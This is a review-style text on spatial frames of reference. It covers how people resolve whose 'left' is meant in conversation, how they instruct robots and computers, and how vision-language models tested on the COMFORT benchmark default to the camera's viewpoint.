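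Levinson and colleagues argue that such habits shape how people think about space, though other researchers disagree. In their best-known task, a person memorises a row of objects on one table, turns round, and rebuilds the row on another. Speakers of languages that rely on fixed bearings tend to preserve the row's compass direction, while speakers of languages such as Dutch tend to preserve its left-to-right order. The task requires no speech, so Levinson's group takes the difference as evidence that language affects memory.

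Li and Gleitman replied that the task has no single correct answer and that people use the available cues to choose a solution. In their experiments, American students changed their answers when the researchers added landmarks. On this view, people's surroundings and way of life could influence both how they speak and how they remember, without language causing the difference. Levinson's group countered that the landmarks had led the students to use an object-centred frame rather than fixed bearings.

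Researchers have found nine communities across Asia, the Americas, Europe and Oceania where the frame people prefer in speech differs from the one they prefer in nonverbal memory tasks. These cases are evidence against the idea that language alone determines the preference, but they are exceptions, and the two preferences match in many other places. Beller and colleagues described the debate as still open in 2015.

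A listener can't tell which frame a speaker will use just from knowing the speaker's language. Some German speakers in the study by Coventry and colleagues saw nothing turn and heard no example of either frame. For their first picture, 27 gave an object-centred description and 24 gave a viewer-based one.

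## How two people agree on a perspective

Two people facing each other across a table have to agree on whose left "left" refers to, unlike the lone viewers in most of these experiments. Either person's viewpoint works if both people use it. If they use different ones, neither may notice until one of them puts a cup on the wrong side.

### Real and imagined partners

In 1993 the psychologist Michael Schober compared speakers who described locations to a real partner with speakers who imagined one. Some partners shared the speaker's view, and others saw the display from a quarter or half turn away. *Flexible spatial perspective-taking* (Galati and Avraamides, 2013) reports that speakers used phrases like "to your right" more often when the viewpoints differed.

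Schober also found that speakers with real partners were more egocentric than speakers with imagined ones. Some later papers reverse this result, including Loy (2023), *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, which describes Schober's speakers as more likely to adopt the perspective of a real addressee. But Schober reports the result in his abstract as it is given here, and Galati and Avraamides describe it the same way.

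The likely reason, proposed in *Listeners use speaker identity to access representations of spatial perspective* (Ryskin, Wang and Brown-Schmidt, 2016), is that a real partner can ask for clarification and an imagined one can't. With a real partner, a speaker can start with the easier description and rely on the partner to ask if "left" is confusing. Ryskin and colleagues add that if speakers avoid switching viewpoints whenever confusion is easy to fix, switching is probably hard.

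Schober also found that when listeners became speakers, they took their partner's perspective about as often as their partner had taken theirs. Suppose Ann describes places from Bob's viewpoint, and then Bob takes over. To match Ann, Bob would speak from her viewpoint rather than keep using his own. The pair would still follow the rule that the speaker adopts the listener's viewpoint, but "left" would change direction when they swapped roles.

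### Sharing the effort

In 1986, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that people in conversation try to minimise their combined effort, not just their own. When two people see the car from different sides, one of them has to convert between viewpoints. A speaker who says "left" and means their own left leaves the conversion to the listener, while one who says "on your right" has already done it. If the principle holds, whoever finds the conversion easier will usually do it.

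Schober tested this prediction in a chapter of *Spatial Language and Dialogue* (edited by Coventry, Tenbrink and Bateman, 2009). He selected people with high or low spatial ability and paired them with partners of similar or different ability. High-ability speakers took their partner's perspective more often overall, but that alone proves little because low-ability speakers may have been unable to do the same. The changes within mixed pairs are better evidence. As they talked, high-ability speakers with low-ability partners began to use the partner's perspective more, and low-ability speakers with high-ability partners used it less, which shifted the work towards the person who could do it more easily.

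The evidence from viewing angle is less clear. Schober (1995), in *Speakers, addressees, and frames of reference*, had speakers describe locations to partners who saw the scene from various angles. Speakers took the partner's perspective more often when the viewpoints differed, but equally often at 90 and 180 degrees. Schober concluded that the difficulty lies in speaking from a viewpoint other than one's own, whatever the angle. If so, the principle gives speakers no reason to treat the two angles differently. But at both angles, one person's front, back and sides line up with the other's, and angles where they don't line up may be harder.

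The principle can also fit many results after the fact, since egocentric speakers may be relying on a capable listener and other speakers may be helping a limited one. It makes a firm prediction only when researchers measure difficulty separately, as Schober did with spatial ability. Even then, each person must judge the other correctly. If both assume that the other will convert, the speaker will mean the speaker's left and the listener will take it to mean the listener's left.

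### What another viewpoint costs

Galati, Avraamides and three colleagues also tested a diagonal angle in *The conversational partner's perspective affects spatial memory and descriptions* (2013). In each of 18 pairs, a Director studied seven objects on a table and later described their layout from memory. A Matcher, seated at 90, 135 or 180 degrees from the Director, rebuilt the layout from the description. In one of three rounds, the Matcher was already in that seat while the Director studied the objects.

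Directors who had seen the Matcher's seat in advance remembered it. They drew the layout rotated by about 5 degrees towards the Matcher's side. When the Matcher was at 90 or 135 degrees, they also took longer to imagine facing the way the Matcher would face. They should have been faster if they had memorised the layout from the Matcher's viewpoint. Galati and Avraamides suggest that Directors stored the position of the seat and left converting the layout to the Matcher's viewpoint for later.

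Advance knowledge also affected what Directors said. The table gives the percentage of their spatial expressions that used each person's viewpoint. The remaining expressions fell into neither category.

| Angle between partners | Seat not known in advance: Director's view | Seat not known in advance: Matcher's view | Seat known in advance: Director's view | Seat known in advance: Matcher's view |
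|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 16% | 28% | 15% | 26% |
| 135° | 16% | 23% | 42% | 8% |
| 180° | 22% | 18% | 16% | 24% |

At 135 degrees, Directors who knew in advance where the Matcher would sit mostly used their own viewpoint. Explicit agreements to do this were also more common at 135 degrees than at the other angles. Galati and Avraamides explain this by the principle of least collaborative effort. The Director was already working from memory, so the Matcher took on the difficult conversion between viewpoints.

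The explanation is plausible, but difficulty alone can't explain the results in the table. Directors who learned of the 135-degree angle only when they sat down to talk faced the same conversion, yet they used the Matcher's viewpoint slightly more than their own. Perhaps they didn't have enough time to anticipate the problem. The sample is also small, since each pair had advance knowledge at only one angle, which leaves about six pairs per angle.

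The layout of the objects can affect the choice of viewpoint more than the angle between the two people does. In a second experiment with 24 pairs, the objects formed a symmetrical pattern. Some Matchers sat in line with the pattern, at 135 degrees from a Director who had studied it from an oblique position. When these Directors hadn't known in advance where the Matcher would sit, 45% of their expressions used the Matcher's viewpoint and none used their own. When the Director was in line with the pattern, also at 135 degrees from the Matcher, 9% used the Matcher's viewpoint and 34% used the Director's. A neat row of objects may therefore favour the viewpoint of the person directly facing it.

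Galati, Diavastou and Avraamides (2017), in *Signatures of cognitive difficulty in perspective-taking*, measured how difficult it is for listeners to take a speaker's perspective. Students in Cyprus saw an on-screen overhead view of a round table with two or three CDs on it. An arrow marked the student's own seat and a human figure marked the speaker's. A recorded voice gave instructions such as "Select the CD that is on the right", which on most trials meant a different CD from each viewpoint. The design came from Duran, Dale and Kreuz (2011), in *Listeners invest in an assumed other's perspective despite cognitive cost*.

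The students could not ask whose right-hand side the speaker meant, and their choice depended heavily on who they thought was speaking. They chose from their own viewpoint 95% of the time when they believed the speaker was the experimenter, but only 63% of the time when they believed the same voice belonged to another student. Galati and colleagues suggest that listeners held the experimenter responsible for being clear but were more willing to help a fellow student.

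Across these two experiments, students who mostly used their own viewpoint took 1.2 seconds on average to choose a CD, and those who mostly used the speaker's took 2.3 seconds. These were different people, so some of the gap may reflect who chose each strategy. Responses were slower when the speaker sat at a diagonal (135 or 225 degrees) than at 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The diagonal trials always had three CDs and the others two, so Galati and colleagues ran another experiment that used both two and three CDs at both kinds of angle. Responses were still slower at the diagonals, at 1.417 seconds compared with 1.348.

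A speaker directly opposite was therefore not the hardest case, although 180 degrees should take longest if listeners simply rotate themselves mentally to the speaker's seat. One explanation is that diagonal viewpoints are harder to hold in mind because their axes don't line up with the listener's. But the statistical test grouped 180 degrees with 90 and 270, and only seven of the 25 students in the follow-up used the speaker's viewpoint often enough for its angle to affect them much.

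A listener's own viewpoint can also be hard to use. In the last experiment, the speaker's seat stayed fixed and the arrow for the student's own seat moved around the table. Students who kept to their own viewpoint slowed from 1.7 seconds when the arrow matched the way they faced the screen to 2.3 seconds when it pointed the opposite way. Galati and colleagues say in their abstract that how hard a perspective was to use did not influence which one people preferred. That holds for the earlier experiments, where the speaker's position made no difference to the choice, but in this one, choices from the student's own viewpoint fell from 81% to 69% as that viewpoint became harder to use.

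### Taking a viewpoint unasked

People sometimes adopt another person's viewpoint even when they have no partner to help, so saving a partner effort can't be the only reason for doing it. Tversky and Hard (2009), in *Embodied and disembodied cognition*, showed 190 students a photograph of a bottle and a book on a table and asked, "In relation to the bottle, where is the book?" Some photographs also showed a man sitting behind the table, facing the camera. With nobody in the picture, 3% of answers described the book's position as seen from the far side of the table. With the man there, 25% used his viewpoint and 54% used the student's own.

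The students were not talking to the man in the photograph. Any reader of their answers would have been the experimenter, who saw the photograph from the same side as they did. Converting to the man's left therefore took effort and could only make the answers harder to follow. Tversky and Hard propose that people take an actor's viewpoint to understand what the actor is doing.

Their second study, with 154 students, supports this. All the students saw the man reaching for the book, but only some of the questions mentioned an action, such as "where does he place the book?" Of the answers to these questions, 50% took the man's viewpoint, compared with 33% for questions about where the book was. Mentioning the man without an action did not make students more likely to take his viewpoint, which counts against the idea that they took it just because the question mentioned him.

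An instruction to move a cup also draws attention to an action that the listener will perform. The result therefore suggests that speakers may sometimes take the listener's viewpoint without planning to, and they may not say so. In the first study, only 13% of the students who saw the man specified whose perspective they were using, with phrases such as "to his left".

### Whether listeners start from their own view

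Listeners may be less accommodating in the first moments after hearing a phrase. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) tracked people's eyes as they followed instructions to move objects, some of which the speaker couldn't see. Listeners considered the hidden objects as things the speaker might mean, then had to correct themselves using what they knew about the speaker's view. Keysar argues that people first interpret language from their own perspective and consider their partner's only later, for instance to repair a misunderstanding.

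Other researchers have replied that listeners use the speaker's perspective early too. Ryskin, Wang and Brown-Schmidt review experiments in which listeners at least partly ruled out hidden objects from the start. They also point out that hidden objects pose a different problem from left and right. A listener only has to trace a line of sight to know whether someone can see a cup, but has to work out how the scene looks from that person's seat to know which cup is on their left.

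In *Visuospatial perspective-taking in conversation and the role of bilingual experience* (Ryskin, Brown-Schmidt and colleagues, 2014), listeners heard instructions such as "Go left to the pig with the hat" while looking at a display with one pig on each side. The words "the pig with the" fit both pigs, so listeners could choose before hearing "hat" only if they had already worked out which side "left" meant. When the speaker had the opposite viewpoint, listeners were slower, but they still clearly favoured the correct pig well before the last word. Switching viewpoints also hurt performance, even when listeners were returning to their own.

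Galati and colleagues' eye-tracking results don't fully support either side. When students chose a CD from their own viewpoint, they looked first at the one that fitted that viewpoint more than 90% of the time. When they chose from the speaker's viewpoint, they looked first at the CD that fitted their own 43% of the time. Galati and colleagues take this as a sign that a person's own viewpoint competes with the speaker's. But if these students had always started from their own viewpoint, the figure should have been far above half.

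The evidence better supports a bias towards one's own viewpoint than a fixed first stage in which people consider only that viewpoint. Heller reports in *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication* that conversation partners can consider both perspectives while giving more weight to their own. Samuel (2025), in *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking*, cites recent findings that this bias temporarily disappears right after a person takes another visual perspective.

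### A misunderstanding over "right"

Pairs who can talk freely don't need to guess the right perspective the first time. In *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded 18 pairs of strangers playing the puzzle game *Portal 2*. The players sat in separate rooms and spoke over a voice call. Each saw the game world from their own character's viewpoint. In one exchange, the players, Orange and Blue, face each other while Orange guides Blue out of a box.

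Orange tells the other player, Blue, to go right, meaning Orange's own right, which is Blue's left. Blue asks whether Orange means Blue's right. Orange isn't sure which right Blue means either, and asks. Blue moves to Blue's right and says "this way", and Orange then switches to Blue's viewpoint.

After they fix the mistake, it happens again in reverse. Orange tells Blue to keep going left, now meaning Blue's left, but Blue has also switched perspective and moves to Orange's left. Orange hesitates with an "uh", and Blue confirms that Orange's directions now refer to Blue's left and right. They use Blue's perspective from then on.

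The players first misunderstood each other because each used their own viewpoint, and then again because each used the other's. Blue's demonstration showed what Blue had understood by "right", but the players hadn't said whose directions they would use from then on. A rule such as "I'll always use your left and right" would have prevented the second misunderstanding.

"Go right" is also simpler than "right of the car", because it has no reference object with its own front or sides. The players still took eleven turns to settle what it meant. Tomlin and colleagues chose this single exchange as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such mix-ups happen. They automatically labeled 532 of about 24,500 utterances as requests for clarification, but those cover every kind of confusion.

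### Ways of reaching an agreement

The players' first question was slow to clear up the confusion because it used "right," the word in doubt. At the table, a listener who asks "On the left?" will probably hear "yes" whichever side the speaker means. The listener can ask about the viewpoint directly with "My left or yours?"

A listener can also check the speaker's meaning by demonstrating it, which avoids the ambiguous spatial word. Clark and Krych (2004) filmed pairs in which a director told a builder how to assemble Lego models. When directors could see the workspace, builders pointed at blocks, held them in position and placed them to check that they had understood, and directors often changed their instructions mid-sentence in response. Pairs were much slower when the director couldn't see the workspace, and builders made many more errors when the instructions were recorded on tape. In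 the same way, a listener could hold the cup beside the car's bonnet before putting it down. This only helps if the speaker is watching and the listener gives them time to object.

Speakers can also choose words that mean the same thing from both people's positions. "Closer to you" identifies one side of the car without using left or right. This works for the sides facing the two people, but the bonnet and the rear bumper are each the same distance from both people, so the speaker would have to name the part of the car. Some neutral phrases are too vague. About a fifth of the students who saw the man in Tversky and Hard's first study gave answers such as "next to" or "a foot away", which fit either side of the bottle.

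Once a pair has settled on a rule, keeping to it saves work. Garrod and Anderson (1987) found that as pairs talked, they often developed their own rules for what spatial expressions meant. Agreed descriptions also get shorter. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) gives the example of a pair who needed 11 words on the third trial and four on the sixth.

Listeners can remember a different viewpoint for each speaker. Ryskin, Wang and Brown-Schmidt had 49 students follow instructions that alternated at random between two viewpoints, with an arrow showing which one applied. The students' eye movements showed that they understood the instructions better when each viewpoint had its own voice than when one voice used both. Because of the arrow, students already knew which viewpoint the speaker meant, so the voices helped them apply it rather than choose it. Outside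 the laboratory, listeners have no arrow, and those who rely on a speaker's usual viewpoint can misunderstand when the speaker switches without saying so.

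## How people speak and listen when the partner is a machine

A robot that hears "left of the car" needs a prior, an estimate of how likely each reading is before it considers the scene or the conversation. A prior based on conversations between people may mislead the robot, because people speak and listen differently when they believe their partner is a machine.

### The first robot studies

In several experiments from the early 2000s, summarised by Loy, people usually spoke from the robot's viewpoint. In a 2001 study by Moratz, Fischer and Tenbrink, people directing a robot often spelled out a route, with phrases such as "drive north from your point of view", when they could have named the goal, as in "drive up to the right cube". In Fischer's 2006 study, people giving a robot directions for moving objects around a floor used the robot's viewpoint almost exclusively, and some stood up to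 align themselves with it.

Fischer found in 2005 that people almost always took the viewpoint of a robot that didn't speak, but used more varied expressions, some of them from their own viewpoint, with a robot that could talk. Loy concludes that people at the time saw robots as poor collaborators who needed help with perspective. The task may also have contributed, since "forward" and "turn left" naturally refer to the body that is moving, but that wouldn't explain why people spoke differently to a robot that talked.

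Later results were mixed. Carlson, Skubic and colleagues (2014) had people describe where an object was in a virtual environment to either a human or a robot avatar. According to Loy, participants spoke from their own viewpoint more often when addressing the robot. They also used fewer words and more fixed descriptions, such as "the cell phone is on the table by the bed", while they gave the human avatar step-by-step directions such as "go forward, turn right". A phrase like "on the table" needs no viewpoint, so people may have been avoiding the choice of viewpoint as much as leaving the robot to work it out. Xiao and colleagues (2021) found no difference between human and robot addressees.

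### Instructions for a partner across the table

The most detailed counts come from a setting similar to the cup and car example. For *Spatial References and Perspective in Natural Language Instructions for Collaborative Manipulation* (2016), Li, Scalise and colleagues showed 120 online participants pictures of a table with 15 coloured blocks and a silhouetted figure on the far side. A red arrow marked one block. Participants wrote an instruction telling the figure to pick up that block, as though the figure couldn't see the arrow.

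In *Natural Language Instructions for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Scalise, Li and colleagues, 2016), some participants read that a silhouetted figure was a person and others read that it was a robot. Both groups saw the same silhouette, and only the word for the partner differed.

Four raters then sorted 1,400 of the instructions by viewpoint. In a second study, 356 new participants read the instructions and clicked on the block they thought each one meant, with ten answers per instruction.

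| Viewpoint | Example | Instructions | Correct clicks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| partner's, stated | "the block on your left" | 339 (24%) | 66% | 16.9 s |
| writer's, stated | "my left most blue block" | 15 (1%) | – | – |
| needed but not stated | "to the left of the yellow block" | 454 (32%) | 62% | 17.8 s |
| not needed | "closest to you" | 589 (42%) | 80% | 11.4 s |

About 58% of the instructions depended on a viewpoint, and more than half of those didn't specify whose. Only 15 explicitly used the writer's own viewpoint, which is too few for a useful accuracy figure.

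In one study, people stated the partner's viewpoint in 28.1% of instructions to a supposed human and 20.6% of instructions to a supposed robot. They wrote "please" about half as often to the robot (3.2% against 6.1%), although the instructions were about equally long. Loy cites this study as evidence that people use the partner's viewpoint more with robots, and elsewhere as evidence that they use it less, but the figures support only the claim that they use it less.

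The gap is less certain than it looks because the statistical test treated all 1,400 instructions as independent. Each participant wrote up to 14 of them, so a few people with strong habits could have affected the result. Some participants may also have meant the robot's left but omitted "your", so the gap does not show that people used their own viewpoint more with the robot.

In the second study, instructions that avoided viewpoints had a clear advantage. Stating the partner's viewpoint seems to have helped very little, because accuracy was only four percentage points higher than when the writer stated no viewpoint, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But the readers saw the table from the writer's side, so to follow "your left" they had to work out what the silhouette would see. A robot in the silhouette's place wouldn't have to do this, so the 66% accuracy probably understates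 how well "your left" would work for it.

Instructions that didn't specify a viewpoint were sometimes still clear. Li and colleagues give the example of a block "all the way on the right side by itself". Only one block stood by itself, so readers could find it without knowing whose right the writer meant. Li and colleagues recommend that robots giving instructions use descriptions that don't depend on a viewpoint when possible.

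### What an unstated "left" might mean

Of the 354 instructions that stated a viewpoint, 96% used the partner's. That share may not hold for the 454 that needed a viewpoint but didn't state one, because writers who switch to the partner's viewpoint have a reason to say so, while those who keep their own may think "left" is clear enough.

The counts leave room for almost any answer. Suppose the 339 instructions that stated the partner's viewpoint were 60% of all those that used it. The total would then be 565, so 226 of the unstated instructions would also use the partner's viewpoint. The other 228, about half, would use the writer's own. Changing the 60% changes the result sharply:

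| Share of partner-viewpoint instructions that said so | Share of unstated instructions from the writer's own viewpoint |
|---|---|
| 43% | 0% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% |

Tversky and Hard's photograph study gives a rough idea of the true rate. A quarter of the students who saw the man took his viewpoint, but only 13% said whose viewpoint they were using, so at most about half of those who took his viewpoint said so. At that rate, no more than about a quarter of the unstated instructions would use the writer's own viewpoint. But those students weren't instructing the man, and people giving instructions may take more care.

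People may also take less care when nobody will act on what they write, as was the case with the silhouette. Galati and Avraamides describe an experiment by Roche and colleagues in which speakers clarified their spatial descriptions less often when they suspected that their partner was a confederate who didn't really need the information.

The dataset could narrow this range because it records which block each writer meant. When an instruction picks out different blocks from the two viewpoints, the intended block shows which viewpoint the writer used. Li and colleagues do not report how often writers used each viewpoint.

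### When the machine does the talking

In other experiments, the machine speaks and the person listens. These experiments are only indirect evidence about how people instruct robots, but they measure which viewpoint people choose when nobody states one.

Duran and colleagues played listeners recorded requests for one of two identical objects on a table, such as "give me the folder on the right". The speaker's seat moved around the table between trials. The researchers classed listeners as egocentric if more than 70% of their choices followed their own viewpoint, othercentric if more than 70% followed the speaker's, and mixed otherwise. When listeners believed the partner was a computer simulation, 52% were othercentric and 9% mixed. More were egocentric when they believed the partner was a real person. *Pooling the ground* attributes this to a live partner's ability to take the listener's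 viewpoint if necessary or ask a clarifying question.

Loy and Vera Demberg ran a similar task online a decade later and found the opposite. The listener's avatar sat at the bottom of an on-screen table, with the partner's avatar beside it or across from it. The first experiment (274 people) used only "left" and "right", and the second (220 people) only "front" and "back". The third (284 people) used all four words and compared two computers, one with a dated start-up screen and a crude synthetic voice, and one that looked modern and sounded better.

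| Words | Partner | Egocentric | Othercentric | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, right | human | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| left, right | computer | 89% | 9% | 1% |
| front, back | human | 8% | 86% | 6% |
| front, back | computer | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| all four | basic computer | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| all four | modern computer | 60% | 13% | 27% |

Listeners were more egocentric with a computer than with a human, and more so with the modern computer than with the basic one. The difference between human and computer partners was large and clear for "front" and "back" but small for "left" and "right", where the comparison of egocentric listeners just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

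The direction word affected listeners' interpretations much more than the partner did. With a computer opposite them, 89% of listeners took "right" to mean their own right, but 64% took "front" to mean the computer's front. Loy suggests that people find it easier to convert front and back than left and right. A single prior for all direction words would be badly wrong for some of them.

This could also explain why so many listeners in the third experiment were mixed. Someone who followed the majority for each pair of words would use their own viewpoint on half the trials and the computer's on the other half. It can't be the whole explanation, because Duran and colleagues also used all four words and found few mixed listeners.

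### Have people come to expect more of machines?

Loy and Demberg attribute the reversal to rising expectations of computers. Under the principle of least collaborative effort, partners share the work according to ability, so listeners should do more of it for a computer they think is limited. People thought most computers were limited in 2011, but by 2021 they may have expected a computer to allow for their viewpoint.

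The third experiment is the best evidence that expectations matter, because it randomly assigned people to the modern or the basic computer, and both groups did the same task in the same month. Even there, the basic computer's voice was slightly harder to understand, so the computers differed in more than how capable they seemed.

But the comparison between computers doesn't fully explain the results with humans. Ability alone would explain the first two experiments only if listeners expected a computer to handle viewpoints better than a human stranger would. It seems at least as likely that people make more effort for a person. That would also fit Li and colleagues' finding that participants said "please" more often to a human and stated the human's viewpoint more often.

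Differences in method may have contributed to this. Duran and colleagues told listeners only who the partner was, whereas Loy and Demberg gave the human a recorded woman's voice and the computer a synthetic one. They argue that the voices could have strengthened an effect but not reversed it. That is right if only one influence is at work, but if people both help limited partners and make an effort for partners who seem human, a real voice could lead them to do more for the human than for the computer.

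The other differences are less likely to have caused the reversal. Duran and colleagues gave listeners 20 trials with differing viewpoints, half of the total, while the later experiments gave them six or eight, about 15% of the total. More practice might have made listeners more othercentric overall, but there is no obvious reason it would do so only with a computer. The effect of exclusions is harder to judge. In the first experiment, Loy and Demberg dropped 175 of the 524 people they recruited for doubting that the partner or the interaction was genuine, and those who remained may have been unusually trusting.

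There is fairly good evidence that people leave more of the work to a machine that seems capable. It is plausible that rising expectations caused the reversal since 2011, but this is untested. The obvious test would be to repeat the original task unchanged. The latest of these experiments took place in May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Loy and Demberg expected listeners to become even more egocentric with computers as the technology improved.

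### Changing frames during a task

A person's first instruction may not predict which reference point they will use in the next. In *Reference-Based Manipulation*, 12 people arranged objects in virtual reality by speaking and gesturing to what they believed was an intelligent system. A hidden operator carried out their 903 instructions. One participant wanted an object moved "onto the black box", then three boxes "closer to me", and then said "drop it to ground". The participant used an object, their own body and the surroundings as reference points within one short sequence, without announcing the changes.

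Across the study, 57.8% of references relied on an object, 27.4% on the speaker and 14.8% on the surroundings. These figures overstate how often a direction could change with viewpoint, because some references, such as "onto the black box", mean the same from every side. The researchers judged the frame ambiguous in 10.2% of cases, including "put it to the right of the table". In a separate count of what people left unsaid, 19.8% of references didn't specify the frame, as in "move it to the right".

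In those cases, participants expected the system to interpret "right" based on the way they were facing. That supports the speaker-centred reading, but the system had no robot body, and so no right-hand side of its own to confuse with theirs.

A robot that shares a room with people can often see their gestures as well as hear their words. Islam, Gladstone and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Referring Expression Comprehension in Human-Robot Interaction*, recorded 66 people describing objects to a mobile robot, with phrases such as "the box to my right" or "the box to your left". In a survey afterwards, 63 of the 65 people whose data they kept preferred combining speech with gestures such as pointing, though some sessions had encouraged them to do so, which may have influenced their answers. Pointing can settle many cases of "left" that would be ambiguous in writing, so a prior based on written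 instructions matters most when the robot can't see the speaker or the speaker doesn't point.

People also change how they describe things when an instruction fails. Kim, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Speech-to-Spatial*, had eight people guide a colleague to items on a shared computer screen. The colleague was told to take every instruction literally, as a simple machine might. The instructors relied mostly on features such as colour or file type (57.6% of references), and turned to relations such as "the one to the left of the yellow file" when features weren't enough. If that failed too, they steered the cursor with phrases such as "a little more to the left". Both people saw the same screen, so "left" caused no conflict. If they had faced each other across a table, such a correction would have raised the question of whose left was meant, just after another instruction had failed.

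A failure can also change which viewpoint the speaker uses. Loy cites a 2022 study by Yadollahi and colleagues in which children as young as seven began from their own viewpoint, then accommodated a small humanoid robot after it failed the task. A robot that puts the cup in the wrong place should lower its confidence that the next "left" uses the same viewpoint as the last. Simply switching to the other viewpoint is risky too. The two *Portal 2* players both switched after their first mix-up and misunderstood each other again.

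### Three fixed rules

When a person facing a robot says "left of the car" without a gesture, none of this evidence makes it safe to assume one reading. Among Li and colleagues' 808 instructions that depended on a viewpoint, at least 42% used the partner's viewpoint and at most 58% used the writer's. Those figures combine human and robot partners, and instructions to robots alone may favour the writer's viewpoint more. The blocks also had no fronts, so the figures leave out a reading that a car allows, in which "left" means the car's own left.

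A simple way to handle the uncertainty is to have the robot always use the speaker's viewpoint, which would put the cup behind the car's rear bumper. In support of this rule, Li and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Trafton and colleagues, in which people who gave a robot an ambiguous instruction preferred it to take their viewpoint. The rule also suits systems without a body, and it will suit more robots if people increasingly leave the conversion between viewpoints to machines. It would have failed in the early robot studies, where people mostly spoke from the robot's viewpoint. Even in Li and colleagues' data, it would be wrong for every instruction that used the partner's viewpoint without saying so.

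Always using the robot's viewpoint would put the cup in front of the bonnet. Li and colleagues note that most earlier work on robots assumed this rule for both tabletop tasks and navigation. The rule makes sense for "turn left", which tells the robot how to move its own body. It also has some support for identifying objects, since Moratz and Tenbrink (2006) found that people intuitively used the robot's viewpoint. The support is weaker for placing a cup beside a car, especially if the robot talks and seems capable. In Fischer's 2005 study, people sometimes gave descriptions from their own viewpoint once the robots could speak, even with the robots of that time.

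Under the third rule, the robot would use the reference object's own left whenever that object has a front, so it would put the cup on the car's left, the side nearest the robot. An advantage of this rule is that the answer doesn't depend on where anyone is sitting. It also fits how English speakers seem to prefer object-centred descriptions of things with fronts. But that preference is better established for "in front of" than for "left of", so the rule is more reliable for putting the cup in front of the car than to its left. The rule doesn't apply to a ball, which has no front, so the robot would still have to choose between the other two rules.

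The experiments with machine partners barely test the third rule. Li and colleagues left out object-centred readings because their blocks had no fronts. Duran and colleagues, like Loy and Demberg, used requests that named no reference object.

Any of the three rules would at least make the robot predictable. If it always took "left" to mean the speaker's left, a regular user could learn this and adjust, much as people settle on shared rules with each other. A new user would have no chance to learn the rule before the first mistake unless the robot stated it at the start.

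A robot could instead learn each user's habits. In Loy and Demberg's first two experiments, more than nine in ten listeners mostly kept to one viewpoint. In *Individual Differences in Spatial Orientation Modulate Perspective Taking in Listeners*, Loy and Demberg (2023) grouped listeners with a statistical method instead of a fixed cut-off and again found stable groups. Listeners' choices were related to their spatial orientation ability, but not to their social preferences or their ability to suppress a habitual response. In *Partner effects and individual differences on perspective taking*, a related experiment with 180 people and a computer partner, Loy and Demberg (2022) found that listeners with better spatial orientation took the computer's viewpoint more often. But 36% of those listeners did not keep mostly to one viewpoint once the requests included all four direction words. A robot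 would therefore have to learn a person's habits for "left" and "right" separately from those for "front" and "back".

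## Which frame vision-language models assume

When a question about a picture doesn't specify a viewpoint, most vision-language models answer from the camera's viewpoint. If a robot's camera faces the same way as the robot, this is the robot-centred reading, and the cup ends up in front of the bonnet. The most detailed evidence for this default comes from COMFORT, the test in which Lee and colleagues asked each question with no viewpoint stated and then with each of three viewpoints named.

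### A ball circling a car

COMFORT uses computer-generated pictures in which a target object circles a reference object in steps of 10 degrees, giving 36 pictures per scene. Some scenes contain only two balls. Others contain a basketball, a person as the addressee, and one of ten reference objects with a front, such as a car, a chair or a dog. The person faces right in the picture and the reference object faces left or right, so neither faces the same direction as the camera.

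For each picture, the model answers a yes-or-no question such as "Is the basketball to the left of the car?" Lee and colleagues record the model's probability of "yes" relative to "no" and plot it as a curve as the basketball moves around the car. Models tend to answer "yes" too often, so the researchers rescale the probabilities to run from 0 to 1. They then compare the curve with the cosine rule three times, using the camera's left, the addressee's left and the car's own left. The viewpoint with the smallest error is the model's preferred one. The error is 0 for a perfect fit and about 46 for random answers.

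Lee and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives four of the models' errors on questions that named no viewpoint, averaged over "left", "right", "in front of" and "behind".

| Model | Camera's viewpoint | Object's own | Addressee's |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 15.8 | 54.3 | 51.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20.8 | 45.7 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 41.8 | 42.3 | 42.3 |

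Six of the nine models gave answers that best fit the camera's viewpoint. The other three, all from the BLIP family, showed no clear preference and often misjudged which objects were in the picture.

The averages hide differences between direction words. GPT-4o's answers about "right" fitted the camera's viewpoint much better than the object's (an error of 24 against 57), but its answers about "behind" fitted both about equally well (38 against 37). A robot relying on GPT-4o would probably interpret "right of the car" from its own viewpoint, but it would be hard to predict which viewpoint it would use for "behind the car".

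The scenes with two balls test the projection, and their question did name the camera's viewpoint. The same six models used reflection, so "in front of the ball" meant the side nearer the camera.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the models follow English conventions. This conclusion is reasonable for reflection but less clear for the frame of reference, because English speakers seem to prefer the object-centred reading, at least of "in front of", when the reference object has a front.

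### When the question names another viewpoint

The models did badly at frame transformation when the question named a viewpoint. Lee and colleagues marked answers right or wrong using the hemisphere rule's 90-degree limit. From the camera's viewpoint, InternLM-XComposer2 was right 86% of the time and GPT-4o 78%. GPT-4o averaged 60% across all three viewpoints, so it averaged about 51% on the other two.

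A score near 50% could mean that the model was guessing or that it always answered from the camera's viewpoint. The addressee and the reference object both face sideways, so the region to the camera's left covers only about half of the region to their left. A model that ignored the named viewpoint and answered perfectly from the camera's would therefore score 50%. Always answering "yes" would score 47.2%, which is what the model GLaMM scored from each of the three viewpoints.

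The wording of the prompt may cause some of the errors. Adding "from the camera's viewpoint" lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy by 15 points and InternLM-XComposer2's by 7, even though both models already preferred that viewpoint.

The answers were also inconsistent. A model that accepts "left" for a position should reject "right" for it, but GPT-4o was not significantly better at this than random guessing.

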